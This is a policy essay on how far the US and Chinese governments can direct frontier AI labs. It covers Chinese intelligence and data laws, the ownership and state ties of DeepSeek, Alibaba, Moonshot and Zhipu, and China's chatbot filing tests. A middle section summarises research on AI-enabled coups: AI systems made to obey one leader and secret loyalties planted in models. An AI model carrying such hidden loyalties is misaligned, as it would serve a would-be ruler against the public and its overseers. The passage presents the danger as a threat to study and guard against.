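# Can one government direct several AI labs? State power over AI companies in China and the United States

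## What it means for one government to direct several AI labs

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best capability of the day. There are few of them, and almost all have their headquarters in the United States or China. They compete for customers, staff and chips, but several rivals fall under the jurisdiction, or legal authority, of the same state. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the US government, and DeepSeek and Alibaba to the Chinese government. Labs remain separate centres of power unless their government can direct them all at once, in which case they form a bloc for that purpose, even if they compete in everything else.

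### The labs and their governments

The main American labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A US order that reached only those three would cover most of the frontier.

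The Chinese labs have more varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are start-ups. Alibaba, which is in online shopping, and ByteDance, best known for TikTok, are internet giants. Chinese labs' models trail closely behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Shen reported in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (2026). Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters (weights) and run them. The leading American labs mostly keep their models' weights private.

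These six are only a selection. Gul counts dozens of Chinese developers with competitive models, among them Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Meituan, a food-delivery company whose LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on a marketplace for AI models in the month of its release. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all announced new releases on the same Friday in July 2026. An order meant for every capable lab in China would have to reach many companies, and the list of companies would keep changing.

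The two groups also differ in revenue. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间*, published by the Chinese business site Huxiu in August 2026, put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that depends on investors' money has to worry about anyone who can delay its next funding round or share listing, which may include the state.

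Google DeepMind is harder to assign to one country than the other labs. Its founders set it up in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters were still in London in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). British law covers its London staff and premises, but its owner is American. In its accounts for 2024, the British company describes its business as research and development for other companies in Google's group (DeepMind, 2025). The British government obtained a promise of priority access to the lab's models for its AI Security Institute in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which it made with Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

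Control of DeepMind shifted further toward the United States in August 2026. Google concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View, and DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, moved from chief executive to a strategic chairman's role, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, as Constantin reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026). A column in ThePrint, *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), treated the loss of the top job as a reason for governments to care about foreign takeovers. The move also matters for state control, because an order has to reach whoever makes the decisions. Google is staying in London and plans to buy another building there, according to Alessi's *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* (2026).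 Britain keeps some power over people and property, but the lab belongs with the American group.

### Legal power, leverage and actual use

People often misjudge how much control a state has over AI companies because they judge it only by whether a law grants that control.

A legal power is an authority, in a statute or a regulation, to give a company an order that it must obey. A government can leave such a power unused, so the text of a rule can be a poor guide to the government's intentions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licence conditions for sending advanced chips and some model weights abroad. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, recounts that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting other controls on advanced chips.

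Leverage is wider and includes anything a state can grant, withhold or threaten that makes a company comply, whether or not a law requires it to. Government contracts are one source. The US defense department made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign of the military's interest in AI. Another source is pressure from officials, which Americans call jawboning. Platformer, a technology newsletter, gives the example of *Murthy v. Missouri*, whose plaintiffs alleged that the Biden administration had coerced social media companies into removing posts. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to bring the case), so it did not settle when persuasion becomes coercion.

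AI companies have now faced the same kind of pressure. OpenAI largely complied with a US government request over access to its models in 2026, according to the think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly complained about "the government picking the customers". This still counts as compliance despite his protest, and a search for a statute would have missed it.

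A power that a government has used is better evidence than a statute or a guess about leverage, because researchers can examine how the company responded. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive (an order restricting which foreign nationals or people abroad may receive a technology) that covered Anthropic's newest models. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company suspended access for everyone, including users the directive did not cover, because it was so hard to work out which users were foreign nationals. Known cases probably overrepresent open disputes, since a company that quietly gives way after a phone call may leave no public trace.

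Announcements give a government less control. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Such a remark may worry a company's executives, but it gives officials no shareholder votes.

### Restraint and compulsion, one lab and all labs

Restraint is an order or request not to do something, such as release a model or sell a company. Compulsion is an order or request to do something, such as hand over data, serve the military or train a model to the state's specifications. A government's success at one is poor evidence that it will succeed at the other.

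Restraining a lab is generally easier than compelling it. The company complies by doing nothing, and officials can usually see whether a product has gone on sale. Open-weight models have to be stopped before release, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. Compulsion requires skilled work from people who may not want to do it. *Architecture Without an Architect* stresses that private firms decide what their labs build, how quickly and with what safeguards. A government that wants to dictate those decisions needs the firm's engineers, who can resign, stall or do the job badly. A state that has blocked many releases may therefore still be unable to make an unwilling lab build a surveillance system.

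Having several labs can make it harder for a government to keep a capability off the market, because one capable lab that ignores the ban can defeat it. But it helps a government that wants a supplier, since the government may need only one lab to agree. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that "A government with only one capable AI vendor would have no leverage." With several vendors, officials can credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere.

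An order to one lab therefore doesn't show that a government can direct them all, because that lab may have depended on a contract or licence that its competitors could do without. Washington's vetting of new models from the leading labs and China's 2026 export controls on AI models both apply to a whole group of companies, whereas the June directive applied only to Anthropic. However, an order to one company can frighten the others into complying, and only their later conduct will show whether it did.

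Five questions bring these distinctions to bear on a particular case:

1. Who gave the order, and on what legal basis? If there was no legal basis, the government was relying on leverage.
2. Was it restraint or compulsion? Some orders mix the two, for instance by forbidding a release until the company hands over the model for testing.
3. How many labs did it reach? The count should include labs that changed course without receiving the order.
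4. Could a lab refuse, sue or leave? Leaving means moving the company, its staff or its models beyond the government's jurisdiction.
5. What did the labs do? A right to sue that no company dares to use offers little protection, and a company may defy an order that looked irresistible on paper.

### Why it matters whether a lab can refuse

The answers affect how much power a government, or its leader, could gain through AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, argues that even dictators need other people's cooperation, which AI could replace. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups, and in the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973 the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. An army or civil service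 of AI systems built to obey one leader would remove that obstacle. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, and institutions that have come to rely on them.

If AI systems will not refuse an order, someone else has to, and the companies that make them are obvious candidates. Forethought therefore recommends that armed forces obtain AI from several independent projects, and that contracts give companies as well as governments the power to veto especially dangerous uses. It considers the danger significantly higher when a single project leads, because no outsider would then have the expertise to check that project's systems for secret loyalties (hidden instructions to serve one person), and the government and the military would both depend on one supplier. Projects of similar strength could set their systems to monitor each other. But in Forethought's view,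 having several labs does not remove the danger, and their number could fall as costs rise, as the leading project uses AI to speed up its own research, or because a government merges them.

Forethought's earlier research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines that merger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The note argues that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies and perhaps improve protection against theft, but that independent centres of power would be lost. This is partly because a president has limited attention, so the fewer the projects, the more closely each will be integrated with the state. A single project could include checks and balances, but these would be policies, which a later government could drop more easily than it could abolish competition. The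 note's best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good.

The case for several projects depends on their being independent of the government as well as of each other. Five companies that must all obey the same order offer no more protection against it than one would, so at least one of them must be able to refuse. But a lab that can refuse an illegal order can probably also refuse a sensible one, such as an instruction to hold back a dangerous model. Forethought itself suggests that several projects might need a central body's approval before training much more capable systems.

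Some arithmetic shows how much depends on independence. The numbers are invented. Suppose a government gives an improper order to five labs, and each refuses with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all five obey is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

With one lab it would be 30%. Now suppose there is an even chance that the government holds a lever that none of them can resist. If it does, nobody refuses; if it does not, the earlier figure stands. The chance of at least one refusal becomes

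0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.83 ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

Adding labs does little to fix this. Ten labs would raise the first result from 83% to 97% but the second only from 42% to 49%, and the second could never exceed 50%, however many labs were added. Past the first few companies, finding out whether the common lever exists is more useful than counting labs.

One lab's refusal is enough to stop the work only when the government needs every lab. If the government needs just one willing supplier, all five labs must refuse, and even without the lever the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A lab that refuses alone will not prevent the work in that case, but it can still take the order to court or to the newspapers if the law lets it speak.

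## What China's intelligence and security laws can require of an AI lab

A lab in China may not speak publicly about an order from an intelligence agency. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know of it. Critics of Chinese technology companies often cite this article as proof that any such company must spy when told to. Several other Chinese laws also impose a duty to assist, and some apply more directly to an AI lab.

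### The duties to assist

Article 7 states a general duty, and Article 14 lets the state security organs, the intelligence branches of the police, and military intelligence require "necessary" support from organisations and citizens. Under Article 16, these agencies' officers can, with the right papers, enter restricted premises, question staff and examine or obtain files. Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment, though they must return what they took and pay for any losses. A lab could receive demands from two separate chains of command, because military intelligence answers only to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

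The National Security Law of 2015 is vaguer. Its purposes include defending the political system as well as the country, according to DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). China Justice Observer, a legal information site, lists "necessary support and assistance" to the state security organs, the police and the relevant military organs among the duties in the law. The law has no scale of fines for organisations that fail to help.

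The Cybersecurity Law is more precise about who must assist. It places the duty on "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services. A lab that runs a chatbot, or sells developers access to its models over the internet, clearly qualifies. Article 30 requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. China's legislature amended the law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendments kept the duty to assist and added an article in which the state promises support for AI research and closer security supervision of AI.

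Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, organisations must cooperate when police or state security officers need their data for national security or a criminal investigation. The officers must first go through strict approval procedures. Article 36 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police unless the Chinese authorities approve, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains.

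The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 covers war and comparable emergencies. Once the state has ordered mobilisation and its own reserves run short, it may requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises, which would include data centres and chips. Owners must comply, and the state must compensate them. In peacetime, Chinese officials have to rely on the other four laws. The United States also has emergency powers over industry, chiefly in the Defense Production Act.

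### Limits, penalties and the courts

The National Intelligence Law does contain limits. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or disclose business secrets, and Article 31 makes them liable to punishment if they do. But Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, observed soon after the law passed that it never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work", and that the interests it protects range from sovereignty to sustainable economic development. Because intelligence work is undefined, requiring that support for it be "necessary" excludes very little.

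The fines for refusing are small. Article 70 of the Cybersecurity Law covers network operators that refuse to help the police or state security (*ネットワーク安全法*, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). The authorities first order the company to correct its conduct. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, the company pays between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan (about $74,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate), and the managers and staff directly responsible pay between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The Data Security Law sets the same ranges for refusing to hand over data.

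Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases of failing to remove banned content, twenty times the maximum for refusing to assist the security services under Article 70. Article 69 also lets regulators suspend the business or revoke its licence, which Article 70 does not. If Chinese labs do obey the security services, the fine is unlikely to be the main reason. An executive would have more cause to worry about officials' leverage over licences, contracts and funding.

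Individuals run a greater risk. Under Article 28 of the National Intelligence Law, a person who obstructs intelligence work may be disciplined by an employer, warned, detained for up to 15 days or criminally prosecuted. Tanner noted that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from a failure to help. An engineer who declined to open a database could not be sure whether the refusal counted as obstruction.

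A company that considers a demand unlawful can complain under Article 27, which gives individuals and organisations the right to report officers who abuse their powers, requires the authorities to investigate and reply, and forbids retaliation. Tanner thought companies might have to file these complaints with the intelligence agencies themselves. He found no procedure for suing or for suspending a demand in the meantime. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue over fines, but it bars suits over acts of state in fields such as defence and diplomacy. A lab might therefore get to court after refusing a demand and paying the fine, but it has no clear way to contest the demand before complying.

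### The dispute over Article 7

Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing and security, read the intelligence law broadly. In his reading, earlier security laws had mostly required people to prevent espionage against China, whereas this one required them to help China gather intelligence and did not expressly allow anyone to refuse. He also noted that the May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must assist, while the final version lists only organisations, state and Party organs, and citizens. He doubted that this change would help companies much, since officials could still approach their staff as individuals.

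Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who founded the website China Law Translate, reads the text more narrowly, and there is a good argument for doing so. If people must assist only "in accordance with the law", Article 7 may add nothing to the specific powers in other provisions, and Article 8 binds the agencies that use those powers. China's counterespionage law makes the narrow reading more plausible. It requires organisations to provide information during an espionage investigation, and they "may not refuse", according to a summary by China Justice Observer (2020). Article 7 contains no such phrase. This difference would not protect a lab for long, because officials who met resistance could try the stricter law instead. The 2023 revision, published in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), counts illegally providing any data related to national security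 as espionage in some circumstances.

The dispute became a commercial matter when the United States and its allies questioned whether they could trust Huawei's telecoms equipment. In May 2018 Huawei's Beijing law firm, Zhong Lun, gave an opinion that Chinese law did not oblige the company to install backdoors (hidden ways for the authorities to reach data). Zhong Lun later told the Financial Times that the intelligence law did not compel "malicious activities", which would also breach the privacy protections in China's constitution. Lester Ross, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because it left out the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Other lawyers thought Huawei would find it especially hard to withhold data stored in China, and one of them, Wang Congwei of the Beijing Jingshi law firm,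 said it "cannot refuse".

Huawei then hired Clifford Chance, a London law firm, whose review generally agreed with Zhong Lun, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes the review's disclaimer that readers should not treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law, and adds that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary.

Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, responded to Zhong Lun in March 2019. He found the firm's case unconvincing and, according to Wccftech, concluded that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor. But Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, according to a note by Clarke reproduced in the blog post *Huawei*.

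Much of this argument is about wording, which probably matters less than the courts do. Daum titled his 2019 essay *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. Even if Zhong Lun is right that Article 7 compels nothing improper, a company would still need someone with the authority to tell a state security officer that he had gone too far. According to USCC's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress, law in China does not limit the Party's exercise of power. The commission is a persistent critic of Beijing, but the lack of any procedure for challenging a demand supports its claim. If China had independent courts, judges could read "necessary" strictly and throw out excessive demands, so the broad wording would do much less harm even if Tanner is right about the text.

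The text may still help a company somewhat. Article 16 requires officers to have papers to enter restricted premises, and a lab can insist on seeing them. A lab with influential friends might also persuade a senior official to withdraw the demand, but that depends on bargaining power, and a small start-up would have less of it than Alibaba.

### What officials could demand from a lab

User data is the easiest thing for the state to obtain. Article 35 of the Data Security Law clearly covers chat records and uploaded files, and a lab could hardly claim to have nothing to hand over, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Services for messaging or publishing information must also collect their users' real identities. The duty to hand over data extends to foreigners' data if the company stores it in China, which DeepSeek stated in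 its 2025 privacy policy that it did. NCSC (2023), the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned that these laws give Beijing wider grounds for access even to data that American firms hold in China. People who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers avoid this exposure because their conversations never reach the lab.

The state's power to demand data also appears to cover model weights, because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. The state would not need this power to obtain open-weight models, but it would matter for unreleased models and for the training data and internal tools that labs rarely publish.

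Staff time is harder to compel. "Technical support" easily covers an engineer who retrieves a suspect's chat records and explains them to the police. It much less clearly covers a team that spends six months training a model for military intelligence. Officials could argue that it covers both, since the law sets no upper limit on support, but they would still depend on the team to do good work. An agency that wants a capable model will probably do better to pay for one. Article 12 of the National Intelligence Law offers this more practical route, since it lets intelligence agencies form cooperative relationships with organisations and entrust work to them.

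The Huawei question also applies to how a model behaves. Officials might want a chatbot to report certain users, or a coding model to leave weaknesses in the software it writes for foreign customers. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers from installing malicious programs, and a lab could cite it to refuse. But the agency would be unlikely to accept that its request was malicious, and the lab would again have no obvious court to turn to. Open censorship has a much firmer legal basis than these demands. Network operators must stop the transmission of banned content, and they face the heavier penalties of Article 69 if they don't.

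These duties apply to every lab in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so the state has legal power over all of them. In practice, intelligence agencies would make demands of one company at a time, and the secrecy rule would keep that company from finding out whether its rivals had complied. The state can also influence companies less formally, through its shareholdings and the Party organisations inside them.

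### Evidence that labs have helped

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went beyond access to the company's open models, and that DeepSeek shared user information with China's surveillance apparatus. The official also said the company was named more than 150 times in procurement records of China's armed forces and defence industry. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

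The number of mentions doesn't show how much DeepSeek itself helped the military. If a military hospital bought a server with a DeepSeek model already installed, the purchase record could name DeepSeek even though the company had no part in the sale. Evidence of direct help would have to show that DeepSeek's own staff did work for the army, or that an agency had its user data. The official asserted both kinds of help but published no proof.

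The allegation against Alibaba came from a White House memo, which the Financial Times reported in November 2025. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States and gave the authorities access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify these claims either, and Alibaba called them completely false.

Even if both allegations are true, they do not show that anyone used the laws. The official described DeepSeek's help as willing, and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it could have served the military for ordinary commercial reasons. Willing help does not show what would happen to a lab that refused. To learn that, outsiders would need to see a legal demand and the company's response, but Chinese secrecy law makes disclosing them dangerous. Under Article 29 of the National Intelligence Law, leaking secrets about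 intelligence work can lead to 15 days' detention or prosecution. China has since added a category of "work secrets" that fall short of state secrets, which makes it even less clear what counts as secret, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025).

American governments have nevertheless acted against DeepSeek, mostly by limiting their own use of it. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted its use in state government in early 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). Federal officials considered blacklisting the company but had shelved the plan by June 2026.

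Within weeks, the federal government took a narrower measure. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems, though it did not publish the order until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, exempts national security systems, and lets agencies request exceptions. Private companies and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

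The order rests on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. An interagency council reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation, and Homeland Security then decides for the civilian agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The notice about DeepSeek mentions evidence behind the council's recommendation, but the department did not specify the threats, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected that Washington was using national security to politicise technology and trade (The Dispute Index, *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response*, 2026). The council may have seen secret proof that DeepSeek helped the Chinese state, or it could have made the same recommendation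 without such proof, only because Chinese law allows officials to demand that help.

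## Who owns, funds and supervises DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu

China's intelligence and data laws apply to every company in the country, whoever owns it. Officials may not need to use these laws if the state already holds shares in a lab, has a director on its board or decides whether it can sell its product. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have different owners, but the same regulator decides whether each can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

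| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and voting control | Founder Liang Wenfeng controls almost all votes | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Founder Yang Zhilin runs the company | Founder Tang Jie and chairman Liu Debing are the key controlling shareholders |
| State-backed shareholders | National AI fund, 0.39%; other state investors, roughly 5% indirectly | No large holder of the parent company | Early investors were mostly private | Several local government funds |
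| Golden share | None publicly known, but the national fund reportedly has a special vote | 1% of a media subsidiary | None publicly known | None publicly known |
| Party organisation | Compulsory with three Party members | Party committee | Compulsory with three Party members | Compulsory with three Party members |
| Government customers | Many public bodies run its free models | Public bodies buy its cloud services | Few; it sells mainly to consumers and developers | Public bodies are an important market |
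| Links with other labs | Tencent is an investor | Holds stakes in Moonshot and Zhipu | Alibaba held about 36% in 2024 | Alibaba and Tencent are investors |

### DeepSeek's founder and his investors

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Until then, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it from the profits of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Liang kept control by putting about 20 billion yuan of his own into the round, which some had expected a state chip fund to lead, as Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

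A second round in October was twice as large. It raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, though DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, each invested about 10 billion yuan. The state phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom also invested. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

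The investors got little say in running the company. They became partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a limited partnership that owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, according to registry data in 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). Limited partners supply money and share in the profits, while a general partner makes the decisions. Chengyan's general partner is a company in which Liang holds 99%, so he casts Chengyan's votes. The same company runs the partnership that holds the first-round investors' 7.04%. Liang also owns 25.6% of DeepSeek directly and controls its largest shareholder, Ningbo Cheng'en, which has 49.7%.

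凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's economic interest, direct and indirect, at about 67.4%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to amend a company's articles, merge it or dissolve it. He would just clear that threshold even if every outside partner could vote separately.

The only registered shareholder that Liang does not control is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund. It held about 0.28% after the first round, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported in July, and raised its stake to 0.39% in November. Its rights may matter more than the size of its stake. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary that draws on press reports, the other outside investors in the first round accepted no votes, no board seats and a five-year ban on selling, while the state fund got a vote on matters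 related to computing power. The company has not confirmed these terms. If they are accurate, Liang gave the state fund a vote that Tencent did not get, either because he thought it wise or because he had to.

State money is also present in the partnership, but it is easy to exaggerate. 刘 reports that state capital supplied 27% of the second round. That round bought about 17% of the company, so the state investors' share of DeepSeek from it is

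0.27 × 0.17 ≈ 0.046, or a little under 5%.

China Mobile's 7.65% is likewise a share of the partnership and amounts to about 1.3% of DeepSeek. Shareholders with such small stakes and no votes cannot order Liang to do anything. They might still influence him as customers, since the phone companies run large data centres and sell cloud services to much of the public sector.

DeepSeek's plans to list on the stock market could give the state more leverage than these shares do. 刘 cites market reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, which also invested in the second round, to prepare a Shanghai listing in 2027. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) would have to register the offering. Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list.

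### Alibaba and the two start-ups it invested in

Alibaba is the only one of the four that its founder no longer runs. Jack Ma gave up the chairmanship in 2019, and the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the directors. The parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, Alibaba, like most Chinese internet companies with foreign shareholders, keeps its operating licences in Chinese companies that it controls through contracts rather than ownership. Beijing owns almost none of Alibaba but has leverage over it, because this arrangement works only as long as Chinese regulators and courts tolerate it.

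Alibaba is also a large investor in its competitors. In its annual report for the year to March 2024, it disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Later investors have presumably diluted that stake, as Moonshot's valuation had reached $30 billion by June 2026, according to Jiang. Alibaba also owns part of Zhipu, and its Qwen models compete with both companies' products.

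In principle, these holdings could help the state direct several labs at once, because officials could pressure Alibaba and have it pressure the others. But this would be a weak chain of command.

A minority shareholder such as Alibaba cannot run a start-up against the founder's wishes, and Alibaba would have to use its own influence on the government's behalf. It probably has more practical influence over a start-up through the computing power it sells in its cloud business.

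Zhipu has the closest public ties to the state. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) names Tang Jie, one of the Tsinghua professors who founded it in 2019, and the chairman, Liu Debing, as its key controlling shareholders. China Daily (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds among Zhipu's backers. In 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai invested in it. These cities compete for AI companies, so their stakes don't form a single voting bloc that Beijing controls.

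Public bodies are customers as well as investors. Zhipu sells to them and to private companies, often by installing a model on the customer's own machines, and has built models that monitor city bus traffic and estimate arrival times. The US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it helped modernise China's military. Zhipu rejected the allegation.

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as a milestone for the city. Zhipu now wants to raise 15 billion yuan, mostly to develop models, through a second listing in Shanghai. The plan needs approval from both the CSRC and the Shanghai exchange, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), a filing under Zhipu's registered English name.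 In it, the board describes the plan as "actively responding to national development strategies", the kind of phrase companies write partly to please the officials who read it.

The Hong Kong listing has made Zhipu less dependent on state investors. In July it raised HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) there, far more than the city funds had invested, by selling new shares that increased its share count by only about 4%, according to Taibo's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). But a company incorporated in mainland China must file its overseas share sales with the CSRC, so the regulator still has authority over Zhipu when it raises money from foreigners.

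### Golden shares and Party organisations

A golden share, which Chinese officials call a "special management share", is a small state-held stake that carries special rights. The state investor usually buys 1% of the subsidiary that holds a company's licences and takes no stake in the parent.

ByteDance is the best-known case. In 2021, a company whose owners include a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. At the social network Weibo, a director appointed by a similar investor can veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising, Weibo has told its American shareholders. An arm of the same fund bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023, the Financial Times reported.

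A director appointed in this way sees board papers, hears of plans early and can veto decisions where the subsidiary's articles allow it. On other matters he has one vote and can be outvoted. His formal powers cover only the subsidiary, so the director at Alibaba's media unit has no authority over the engineers who train Qwen. Golden shares are therefore better suited to stopping a company from doing something, especially publishing content, than to making it act. They were designed for news and video businesses, and officials who want to control a chatbot's answers can do so more directly through the filing system described below.

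Communist Party organisations are far more common. The Party's constitution requires a workplace with three or more full members to form one, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. A lab that employs hundreds of graduates of China's best universities almost certainly has enough members. In a large company such as Alibaba, a Party committee oversees many branches.

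The Party organisation's power over decisions depends on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. The Party's constitution gives the organisation no such power in a private company. Its tasks there are to promote Party policy, see that the company obeys the law, and lead the trade union and the Communist Youth League. At DeepSeek, it therefore cannot dismiss Liang or choose which models the company trains.

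A company's Party branch can still have informal influence. Its secretary is often a senior manager, and members who disobey the Party face its discipline as well as their employer's. An official who wants to know what a lab is working on can ask someone in the branch. The company can also use the branch to lobby for land, permits or protection from another agency. Party branches don't publish their minutes, so outsiders know little about how often either happens.

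### How a chatbot gets permission to serve the public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI in July 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers any general chatbot.

The company makes two filings. One describes its algorithm, the algorithm's purpose and its risks. The other covers the model itself and is much more demanding. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Local officials can run their own tests before they pass the case to the national CAC. Officially this is a filing and not a licence, but the company cannot launch until the regulator is satisfied.

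A February 2024 technical standard set the pass marks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion of state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The second list stops developers from passing by making the model refuse to discuss politics at all.

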